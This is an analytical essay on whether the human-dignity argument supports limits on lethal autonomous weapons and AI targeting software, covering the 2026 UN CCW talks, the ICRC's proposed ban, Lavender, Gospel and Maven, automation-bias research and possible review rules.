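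The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, according to the document list of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, and the group adopted its report the next day. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls the report a "significant diplomatic breakthrough" because it sets out elements of an instrument by consensus, though he considers its characterisation of the weapons only "a mixed success" that leaves key questions open. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considers the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations but not a full reflection of the progress made.

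The transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what several states thought was missing from the result. Austria complained that important paragraphs were gone and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on human judgement and control, as well as "ethical considerations". In den Bosch's own summary of the agreed elements covers the characterisation of the weapons, the law of war, human judgement and control, risk reduction and accountability, but has no item on ethics. So it seems that states could not reach consensus even on the mild request for "due regard".

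### The proposed ban on targeting people

The strongest version of the dignity argument supports a presumption against autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC has proposed banning them. Its August 2026 paper includes a clause for the GGE's text. The clause would require states to refrain in all circumstances from developing or using an autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

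The ICRC clause's wording on presence, proximity and contact closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Its wording on target profiles would cover the munition in the valley. The ban would not cover a weapon that targets tanks, even though it kills the crew. The clause would therefore ban hunting people by a profile of the human body, the practice that Sparrow's comparison with vermin fits best.

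States evidently did not adopt the clause banning the targeting of people. The July draft had no such ban, and In den Bosch's summary of the adopted elements does not mention one. Just before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye also said it would join the consensus on the understanding that provisions worded with "must" reflect existing obligations, a description that would hardly have fitted a new ban.

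The reasons the ICRC gives for its ban are mostly about what would go wrong:

- Attacks on people would carry a significant risk of breaking IHL, for instance against soldiers who are surrendering.
- Police and security forces might use the weapons too, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort.
- Governments and armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse them, and criminals or terrorists might obtain them.

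The ICRC's 2025 position paper explicitly leaves ethics and the Martens Clause outside its scope. It refers to "ethical concerns" only in general terms, adding that they "must be addressed in addition to satisfying legal requirements", and does not include dignity among its reasons for a ban. That exclusion is understandable in a paper about IHL, and the ICRC still mentions the ethical dilemma in its public appeals. But its emphasis has changed. When the ICRC first called for the ban, in May 2021, it gave "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" as a reason before it mentioned IHL.

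Rosert and Sauer warned in 2019 against relying on the legal argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. This was the campaigners' main argument, borrowed from the successful campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Unlike a mine, however, an autonomous weapon might eventually be able to make that distinction. The argument would then fail, and governments that had accepted a ban because of it would lose their reason for supporting one. Rosert and Sauer therefore wanted campaigners to put dignity first.

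Their warning applies to part of the ICRC's case. If a munition could reliably recognise surrender and injury, the risk of breaking IHL would shrink, and the ICRC's most fully developed argument would weaken. The danger that armed groups will obtain the weapons would remain, and might grow, because a munition that finds its targets reliably is also more useful to an assassin. But governments could respond to that danger by controlling exports and keeping the weapons for themselves, which is not what the ICRC wants.

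### Why governments disagree

Before the Review Conference in November 2026, the main dispute was over whether to negotiate a treaty or continue talking. In the United Nations transcript, governments on both sides gave reasons that had little to do with dignity.

Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". It argued that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had given convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that these weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. Russia accepted that human control is important for complying with IHL, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

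The United States welcomed what the report says about the need for "control and human judgment in upholding compliance with IHL". It argued that the group needed more time because states had not yet agreed how existing rules apply to these weapons or when a modified system needs a new legal review. It suggested a multi-year mandate, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The United States has also long argued that autonomy can spare civilians, for instance in a 2018 working paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed legally binding rules.

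Türkiye took the firmest position on the legal status of the text. In its statement before adoption, it insisted that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard beyond existing IHL, and that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. It also rejected any duty to share source code or training data.

India wanted the GGE to continue deliberating within the CCW, where the major military powers take part. It objected to parallel forums, consistent with its vote against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, and stressed that states "inhabit different security realities". It also warned against "stigmatization of emerging technologies" and against obstacles to research and peaceful uses. The warning about stigma is a problem for Sparrow's argument, which depends on a shared feeling that letting robots kill people is shameful. A government that wants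 to keep the technology respectable has a reason to resist that feeling, even if it never disputes the philosophical argument.

China's brief statement supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone. An earlier Chinese paper, from 2018, shows how China can favour rules without giving up much. It used the term "lethal autonomous weapon" only for a system that is lethal, works without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can evolve by itself. The brigade's munition matches its targets to a profile and stops after two hours, so a ban based on this definition would not cover it.

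European governments disagreed on how far to go. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol because the technology is advancing quickly and separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, but was open to combining one with political commitments. France supported a combination of prohibitions and regulations and could accept a mandate to negotiate. It was also willing to accept whatever could gain consensus, and it listed technical matters that experts still had to resolve, such as how to test the weapons. Germany, Belgium, France and Singapore submitted a working paper whose options included using Article 8 of the CCW, which allows members to propose new protocols. Britain and Italy welcomed the agreed elements and wanted to build on them, but neither called for a treaty at the preparatory meeting. Britain stressed legal, military and technical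 expertise.

A country that needs new weapons can still support rules for them. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, broadly supported the draft in September and proposed strengthening the paragraphs on bias by replacing "should" with "must", arguing that an army's precautions "are a duty, not an option".

In September, Peru's delegation argued for keeping the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, because compliance with IHL depends on them. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, was also due to chair the committee on autonomous weapons at the Review Conference. Løvold reports that in October Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028. Seven countries from different regions had wanted to move faster, with twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft in 2027.

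The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, argued that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle, and that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The coalition also campaigns against what it calls "digital dehumanisation", an idea close to the mere-object version of the dignity argument. But in November it mainly argued that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

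### Two more years

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words, The News International reports.

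The CCW's 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. The mandate would allow a new protocol to the CCW, but also a political declaration that no state has to obey. The decision kept Schialer's two-year timetable but dropped the commitment to a draft protocol.

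A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems fair. The parties have agreed to work on an instrument, whereas the GGE's earlier mandate was only to formulate elements for one, and Russia could easily have insisted on further discussion alone. But the consensus rule will still apply when the two years end, so any government that now opposes a treaty will be able to block one. Some observers and former military officers think states should be prepared to start a separate process outside the CCW. South Africa, although it wanted negotiations, had warned in September that moving elsewhere would deepen the divisions.

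Thöni also said that states should establish which weapons can be "forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which they can regulate instead. If the talks proceed this way, a government that thinks anti-personnel autonomous weapons violate dignity will have to show that these weapons break that law, or persuade other governments to consider a different standard.

### Dignity as a basis for agreement

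Governments have not necessarily rejected the dignity argument. A consensus text contains only what the least willing government will tolerate, and Panama, for example, wanted the report to include ethics but accepted it without. Many of the 98 states may object to these weapons on principle. But support for a treaty does not prove that a state accepts the dignity argument, since a state can support one simply because it fears that its neighbours will acquire the weapons first.

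Still, diplomats understandably prefer to argue from IHL, because every party to the CCW already accepts that it applies. If a delegate shows that a weapon is likely to break this law, the others cannot easily dismiss the objection. A delegate who appeals to dignity must first persuade them that a machine's choice of target wrongs the person it kills, which philosophers still dispute. An advantage of "human judgement and control" is that governments can agree to it for different reasons. Austria can see it as a limit on what machines may do, and the United States can see it as a way to comply with the law.

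But relying on IHL also gives opponents their best reply. If the whole problem is compliance with existing law, Russia can answer that states should simply obey it. The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing IHL, and has to defend this by arguing that some weapons are too likely to violate it. The dignity argument gives governments that want new law a more direct reason for it, because it identifies a wrong that may remain even when a strike complies with every existing rule. For the same reason, the argument is least acceptable to governments that don't want new law.

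Negotiators who want to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons may not have to choose between the dignity argument and the argument from international humanitarian law (IHL). The ICRC's clause applies "in all circumstances" and makes no exception for accurate machines. If states adopted it because they feared IHL violations, it would still bind them after the sensors improved. Rosert and Sauer's warning that the IHL argument weakens as the technology improves matters more while there is no treaty, because each improvement gives a reluctant government another reason to refuse. It would matter again if a party wanted to withdraw. By then its soldiers might be making more mistakes than the machines it had given up, and the other parties would need a reason for the ban that did not depend on accuracy.

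## Does the argument reach AI that recommends targets to people?

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover the brigade's munition, but probably not the program that ranks the brigade's suspects. That program ranked the man in the valley fourth, but it cannot fire at anyone, and an officer formally decides whether to kill him. Armies have reportedly used similar software to pick thousands of targets since 2023, so it matters whether the dignity argument applies to such recommendations too.

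### The gap in the definition

Paragraph 25 of the report that the GGE adopted in September 2026 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An officer who approves each strike does intervene, so software that only suggests targets to that officer appears to fall outside the definition. The research institute SIPRI reached the same conclusion about an earlier draft.

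The boundary is less clear when an army links its sensors, software and weapons in a network. Earlier drafts, including the December 2025 version from the GGE on LAWS, required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari explains on EJIL: Talk! that this limited the definition to parts a weapon needs to work. A launcher would count, but a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said that the later wording, "operating together", means the same thing and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this, because parts can operate together much more loosely. One sensor may detect a possible target, a program elsewhere may check it, and any of several weapons may strike. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which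 parts make up the autonomous weapon.

Sari also notes that the word "capable", read literally, could cover a sensor or a program just because it can contribute to an autonomous strike. Governments might then have to review that program as part of a weapon, though he finds it unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

The brigade's ranking program is therefore decision support while it sends names to an analyst. If the brigade connected it, unchanged, to an armed drone that attacked the highest-ranked person within range, it would become part of an autonomous weapon. If instead the commander approved the man's name on Monday, and on Thursday software found his phone and launched the strike, the system would be a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive, because a person selected the target. Under paragraph 25, lawyers could argue about whether a three-day-old approval counts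 as intervention by someone "operating the system".

The ICRC treats autonomous weapons and decision-support systems separately. Its position paper on autonomous weapons explicitly excludes decision-support systems, while its FAQ lists them as a separate concern because their output can be unreliable and people may rely on it too much. A legal reason for the separation, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), is that decision-support systems inform a decision to use force, whereas an autonomous weapon applies the force itself and is therefore subject to the law on weapons. The rules on attacks still bind anyone who acts on a decision-support system's advice.

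### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed accounts of such software concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel produces lists of buildings to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. A third tool, Where's Daddy?, alerts officers when someone they have marked enters a particular place, often the family home. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, the writer's own sources confirmed that all three were widely used.

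Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, learns from data about people the army already suspects, finding characteristics they share and then searching for those characteristics in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include belonging to a chat group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

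Most of the figures come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the program was right about Hamas membership in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers act on the program's results without examining the underlying intelligence. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man, and did "dozens of them every day".

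If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not members of Hamas's military wing. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on where officers set the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower scores, and that a looser definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The sample measured only whether someone belonged to the group, not whether the strike hit the right person or how many relatives were at home. Two of the officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

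The Israeli army rejects the central claims. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said "this is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, it denied using AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict whether someone is one. It also told +972 that an analyst must independently examine every target.

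That denial is hard to reconcile with a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023. The head of the data science and AI centre in Israel's Unit 8200 described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, and the army's website has described a tool closely resembling the Gospel.

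There is good evidence that the army has built software to find suspects and buildings. The claims about 37,000 names, 20-second checks and fixed civilian death limits rest on Abraham's unnamed sources, and Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims. An NZ Herald article based on more than a dozen interviews supports part of this account. It reports that some people familiar with the army's practices believe automation made it easier to generate large numbers of low-level targets. The moral question depends heavily on how carefully analysts reviewed each name, which is still in dispute.

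### Maven and the school in Minab

The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that developed from the project Google's employees had protested against. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That average of one target every 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone spent on each decision, since many teams would have worked at once and staff may have prepared targets long before.

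On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, at least 123 of them children, and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review that the government had not released. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline overstates AI's role, because AI was only one of several causes. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir maintains that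 there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

There are still no official findings about AI's part in the strike. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, but Newsweek reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had not released its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person could have reviewed the target carefully or approved it with little scrutiny.

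According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. Commanders evidently concluded that software could help prevent such mistakes even though it may have contributed to this one.

### Evidence on automation bias

Neither war shows how often people accept bad advice from a machine that they would have rejected from a colleague. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal publication 2024) reports an experiment on this question with 9,000 adults in nine countries. (Lauren Kahn, the co-author, is not the philosopher who defends "Weak Restrictionism".) Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or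 an algorithm, and could change their answer.

Participants' trust in the algorithm varied with their experience of AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' overconfidence, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. A short introduction to AI might therefore make army officers more prone to automation bias than no training at all.

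Behavioural research on soldiers is scarce. In a May 2025 experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did a hypothetical military task with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from the nine-country study. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

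It is unclear how far either experiment applies to war. None of the participants had just lost a friend or had a superior demanding more targets, so real officers may check a machine's recommendations less than they did. But in studies of "algorithm aversion", people became more cautious about machines as the stakes rose, so officers might be more careful when deciding whether to strike a house.

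Real accidents provide some further evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, airliners, and US Army and Navy air defences. It finds that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias, which can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, US Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. But people can also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members reported that it was descending, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

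Automation bias may not explain what happened in Gaza. If Abraham's sources are accurate, officers did not check Lavender because their superiors told them they did not need to, and B. knew that his approval added nothing. Better training would not have done much to fix a problem caused by orders.

### Approval without judgement

Heyns and Asaro hold that someone must make a considered judgement about each killing. An officer who formally makes the decision can still fail to do this. B. says he checked only that the target was a man, so a civil defence worker with a high score would have passed as easily as the commander of a rocket crew.

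Little of the legal duty to verify a target was left to the officer. Sari divides that duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target may lawfully be attacked, and confirming that this is the person or object in question. He is writing about autonomous weapons, but the duty binds anyone who decides on an attack. In Abraham's account, surveillance systems gathered the information. The army had assessed the program's reliability once, using a sample, and a general policy made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. The officer had only to confirm that they had the right person, which he did only by listening for a male voice. According to B., most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and this check could not detect that.

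How long a person takes to approve a strike is a weaker test than whether they would probably have refused if the target had been wrong. A soldier who sees someone aim a rifle at him may decide in one second and be right to shoot, while an analyst may spend an hour on a program's summary and find nothing in it that could reveal a mistake. To be able to refuse a wrong target, the person approving the strike needs evidence the program did not select for them, enough time to consider it, and permission to say no.

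By this test, some decision-support systems are worse than some autonomous weapons. The operator of the supervised munition in the valley also had 20 seconds, but she was watching the man on video and might have noticed that he was carrying a pipe. If B. described his work accurately, she exercised more judgement than he did. Yet paragraph 25 would cover her weapon, which can strike without her, but not his software.

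The army could reply that it made its judgement in advance, when it tested the sample and chose a threshold. If nobody understood Lavender's criteria, this reply fails even by Heller's standard, which requires only a human decision about the kind of target. Lowering the threshold when targets ran short is even harder to defend, because whether a man counted as a fighter then depended partly on how many other targets the air force had left.

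### If the wrong is that a machine decides

Other versions of the dignity argument object specifically to a machine making the decision. Formal approval seems to answer them, because an officer orders the strike and the targeted person lives if the officer does nothing. Skerker and colleagues argue that an officer cannot transfer permission to kill to a machine, but an officer who approves a name recommended by a machine has not tried to transfer it.

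This answer is convincing only if the officer really makes a choice. Suppose a judge signs all the search warrants the police bring, but reads none of them. The judge has issued the warrants and must answer for them, but the police have in effect decided whose homes to search. Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's results essentially as an order. If so, the officers had the authority to choose targets, but Lavender's results mostly determined their choices.

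Approving targets blindly still differs from delegating the decision to a weapon. The judge could start reading the warrants tomorrow, and people can blame the judge for not doing so. Similarly, an army can restore human judgement to a targeting list by changing its orders and giving its analysts more time. Once the brigade has launched an unsupervised munition, no one can consider the man. But this difference concerns the killer's responsibility and does little for the man, whom nobody has considered in either case.

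Sparrow's argument about contempt is harder to extend to AI that recommends targets. The polls that support it were about autonomous weapons, and do not show that people feel the same about a target list that an officer approves. Human Rights Watch applies the term "digital dehumanization" to such lists, arguing that sorting people as data may make it easier to harm them, but that is a prediction about consequences rather than an argument about contempt.

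The contempt that Abraham's sources described came from people. One officer called low-ranking suspects "garbage targets". Another said the army didn't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people, so it used unguided ones that could bring down the whole house. An army could adopt the same policies with a handwritten list. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also argues that human choices remained central, but the software may have made those choices easier to carry out. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which Arkin could cite in favour of machines. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier", which Heyns could cite against them.

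### The case for decision support

The best argument for decision support is that it can give people a better basis for judgement. In the valley, a program might find that the man's phone is at a farm every night and that he bought irrigation pipe the day before. A commander who learned this might spare him. Used this way, the software supports the kind of judgement Asaro wants. It also keeps in place a person who can notice something unexpected and who answers for the strike.

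Software that can only remove targets from a list is even easier to defend. A program that compared every proposed target with recent images and flagged possible schools would not choose anyone to kill. It could still do harm if staff took the lack of a flag as proof that a target was lawful, but an army could guard against that by keeping its other checks.

A more accurate method can still lead to more wrongful deaths if it marks more people. According to Abraham, earlier Israeli lists contained only a few dozen senior commanders, and officers built a case against each one. Suppose analysts wrongly included 10 people on a list of 50, an error rate of 20 per cent. A program that is wrong half as often but marks 37,000 people will wrongly include 3,700. The Unit 8200 commander complained in his book that humans were a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. That bottleneck also limited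 how many people the army could kill by mistake. Israeli officers cited by Human Rights Watch said the tools produced as many targets in days as the army had previously found in a year.

Whether software saves lives therefore depends on what the army does with the time it gains. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could improve targeting but finds that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy. However, in December 2023, after striking more than 22,000 targets, the army said the Gospel helped it find enemies quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Nobody outside the army has the data to test this claim. The high death toll does not settle it, because the army might have killed more people without the software.

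An army cannot easily claim that it had no time for proper review. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 200 analysts working 40-hour weeks would finish in less than five weeks. An hour may not be enough, and intelligence can become outdated in five weeks. But the army chose not to spend that time on suspects whom it planned to bomb at home and who posed no immediate threat.

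The claim that someone answers for each strike is also weaker in practice than in theory. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not publicly identified anyone responsible. An officer can answer for a strike only if investigators can find out what the officer saw and why they approved it, and if the government is willing to make the findings public.

### Lists that people compile

Armies reduced people to data long before they had machine learning. An intelligence officer with a card index also records names, addresses and associates, and a commander who approves a strike from such a card knows the target no better than B. knew his. Koch's warning about autonomous weapons applies here too, because an objection to reducing people to data would condemn most military intelligence.

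A supporter of the dignity argument can narrow the objection to the kind of reason that puts someone on a target list. A man might be listed because he fired a mortar on Tuesday, which is something he did, or because his phone use resembles that of mortar crews, which is about what people like him tend to do. The second kind of reason gives him little protection if he is an exception, and he has no way of knowing that changing his phone might get him killed.

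The law of war allows soldiers to kill people because of the group they belong to. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has never fired a shot. But his uniform publicly marks him as a member of the army, and he can usually take it off by leaving. Someone may share a chat group with a militant only because they are cousins. So it seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence for killing someone based on a pattern than for killing a soldier in uniform.

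This narrower objection is mostly about evidence rather than machines. It applies equally to a human analyst who marks a man as a target because he keeps changing phones, but not to a program that finds a video of him firing a mortar. Software increases the scale of targeting and uses patterns too complicated for anyone to state or dispute. A limit based on the objection would have to restrict the evidence an army may rely on, whether a person or a program compiles the list.

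### When the target is a building

The dignity argument applies least to software that recommends buildings as targets. The Gospel marks structures, and a strike on one kills the people inside much as a strike on a tank kills its crew. If Bloomberg's account is right, Maven recommended a site in Minab based on old information. No program selected the children there for matching a target profile, so the argument's comparison with vermin does not fit.

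The duty to make a considered judgement applies to Minab, but here its purpose is to avoid mistakes. The law already requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a careful look at a recent photograph might well have shown that the target in Minab was a school. People made similar mistakes before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The US government said intelligence staff had chosen the wrong building and their databases had the embassy in the wrong place. The families of those killed in Belgrade and Minab have much the same complaint, whether an analyst or a program proposed the target.

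## What could a limit on targeting AI require?

A government that accepts some version of the dignity argument still has to write a rule officers can follow. It could ban machines from striking people, ban machine-generated lists of people to be killed, require a person to judge each strike, or limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks. These rules would have treated the three ways of killing the man in the valley quite differently.

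| Rule | Munition on its own | Munition with a 20-second countdown | Ranked list, then approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine strikes people | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No machine-generated lists of people to kill | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A person judges each strike | Forbidden | Allowed only if the operator looks at the man and decides to strike | Allowed only if the commander properly examines his case |
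| Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | Allowed within the limits | Allowed within the limits | Hardly affected |

### A ban on machines striking people

The contempt version of the dignity argument supports this rule best, since people seem to find it insulting for a machine to hunt human beings. The ban covers the supervised munition because it strikes if the operator does nothing. The brigade could comply by changing the software so that the munition waits for the operator to press a button.

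The ICRC has drafted a clause for such a ban. Its blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, after the Review Conference, says a ban is urgently needed. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE, gives the further reason that developers can reduce the bias in a system but cannot eliminate it, so automated killing would reproduce racism and other prejudices. This argument is based on results, and it also counts against a biased ranking program.

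Missile defence is a weak objection to this rule. Sari notes that the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that engages airborne threats, belongs to a class of weapons in service since the early 1980s, and that more than twenty other states have followed the US Navy in adopting it. The ban would still allow the Phalanx, because it does not aim at people. Speed also matters less when the targets are people. A missile may leave a ship's crew a few seconds to respond, but soldiers attacking a base on foot usually take long enough to cross open ground for someone to decide whether to fire.

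Jamming is the stronger objection. If the enemy cuts the link between a drone and its operator, a drone that is not allowed to choose a human target by itself has to abort its attack. An army that kept the rule could lose ground to one that ignored it. The operator can avoid part of the problem by choosing the target and having the drone lock on before the link fails. Both sides in the war in Ukraine also fly drones guided through optical fibre, which jamming does not affect, though the fibre limits their range.

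The rule also needs careful drafting. Suppose the brigade rewrote its target profile to describe a mortar tube instead of a person carrying one. It could then claim that the munition targets objects, even though it would still kill the man carrying the tube. The ICRC's wording covers any profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons", which would probably include a weapon that homes in on someone's phone, but it is less clear whether it
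 would include the mortar tube. Negotiators could instead base the rule on whom a weapon is likely to kill. That would close the loophole, but it would also cover weapons aimed at crewed tanks, which many more governments want to keep.

### A ban on machine-generated target lists

The best basis for this rule is the narrow objection to killing someone because his behaviour resembles other people's. The mere-object and contempt versions of the dignity argument support the rule less well, for the reasons already given.

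The UN drafts contain no such rule, because they deal only with autonomous weapons. They may even give armies a reason to use lists. Before the GGE adopted its report, the chair put on record an understanding of paragraph 25, which defines the weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, a weapon that attacks a "specific group of targets" that personnel "have themselves determined" is treated differently from one that picks targets within a category. The American directive makes much the same distinction. If a program named fifty suspects and an officer adopted the list, the army could argue that a drone sent after them was not an autonomous weapon. An opponent could answer that the program had determined the group and the officer had only approved it.

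The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "machine-generated". A simple search can find every phone that called a known mortar crew, and a spreadsheet can sort the phones by the number of calls. The brigade's program does something similar, but it uses more data and nobody chose its weights by hand. A ban on all three would forbid ordinary office software. Banning only machine learning would avoid that problem, but it would still allow a crude formula that was wrong more often.

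A limit could forbid software from proposing anyone for attack unless a person has already named them. Analysts could still use it to collect evidence about their own suspects. The brigade could have asked the program about the man on the track only if someone, such as a patrol, had already reported him. Armies would object that this gives up the software's main advantage, finding enemies who hide among civilians. They could also evade the rule by having the program suggest people to watch and analysts then nominate the same people for attack.

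A government could instead require evidence of something a person has done, such as firing a mortar, before putting anyone without a uniform on a target list. This protects the farmer better than a ban on software would, because it also stops a careless analyst. But the rule does not mention machines, so a government could adopt it without relying on the dignity argument.

### A duty to judge each strike

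Heyns and Asaro's claim that someone must consider each killing leads directly to this rule. It is the only one of the four that limits both the munition and the list. But a duty to "judge" is easy to satisfy on paper, so it needs minimum conditions:

- **Time.** The person approving the strike must have long enough to find a mistake. A fixed minimum would be simple to state, though a clear case needs less time than a doubtful one.
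- **Access to the underlying evidence.** A score or a rank is not enough. The commander in the valley should be able to see the drone footage and the phone records, including whatever counts against the program's conclusion.
- **Power to refuse.** A superior must not punish a refusal or set a quota of approvals, and nobody should overrule a refusal without examining the case themselves.

Access to evidence depends on how engineers build the system. At the GGE's last session, one delegation argued that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. The same test would suit a ranking program. If nobody can explain why it ranked the man fourth, the commander has to build the case against him from other evidence or leave him alone.

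The rule cannot apply to missile defence, where nobody has time to consider each target. An exception for weapons that destroy only uncrewed objects would solve this without weakening the dignity argument. Negotiators could exempt artillery by applying the rule only when someone can see or identify the person targeted, but that would give armies a reason not to check whom they are firing at.

An exception for jamming would remove the duty in the battles where armies most want autonomous weapons. Without the exception, a munition that loses its link has to return or destroy itself, so the army gives up as much as it would under the ban on machines striking people.

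### What review would cost

Armed forces also say that review takes too long. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 proposed targets a day, roughly the number that American forces reportedly struck in 24 hours during the war on Iran. The 15 minutes below is an assumption, not any army's standard.

At 20 seconds each:

1,000 × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

At 15 minutes each:

1,000 × 15 minutes = 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours

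250 ÷ 8 = 31.25, so 32 reviewers on eight-hour shifts

At the faster rate, one person could therefore approve all 1,000 targets in a single shift, while the slower rate would require 32 people. With a five-day week, the headquarters would need about 45 people to cover every day, and requiring a second opinion on each target would double that. An army that can strike 1,000 targets a day needs far more people than this to maintain and arm its aircraft. For targets that staff prepare in advance, the cost of more reviewers is therefore a poor reason to limit each check to 20 seconds.

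The calculation leaves out several factors. Reviewers need training and often a second language, so an army may not be able to find 45 of them quickly. Nobody concentrates for eight hours without a break. Some targets, such as a tank in a field, take only a minute to review, while others take a day. A fifteen-minute review is also useless if the reviewer sees only the program's summary.

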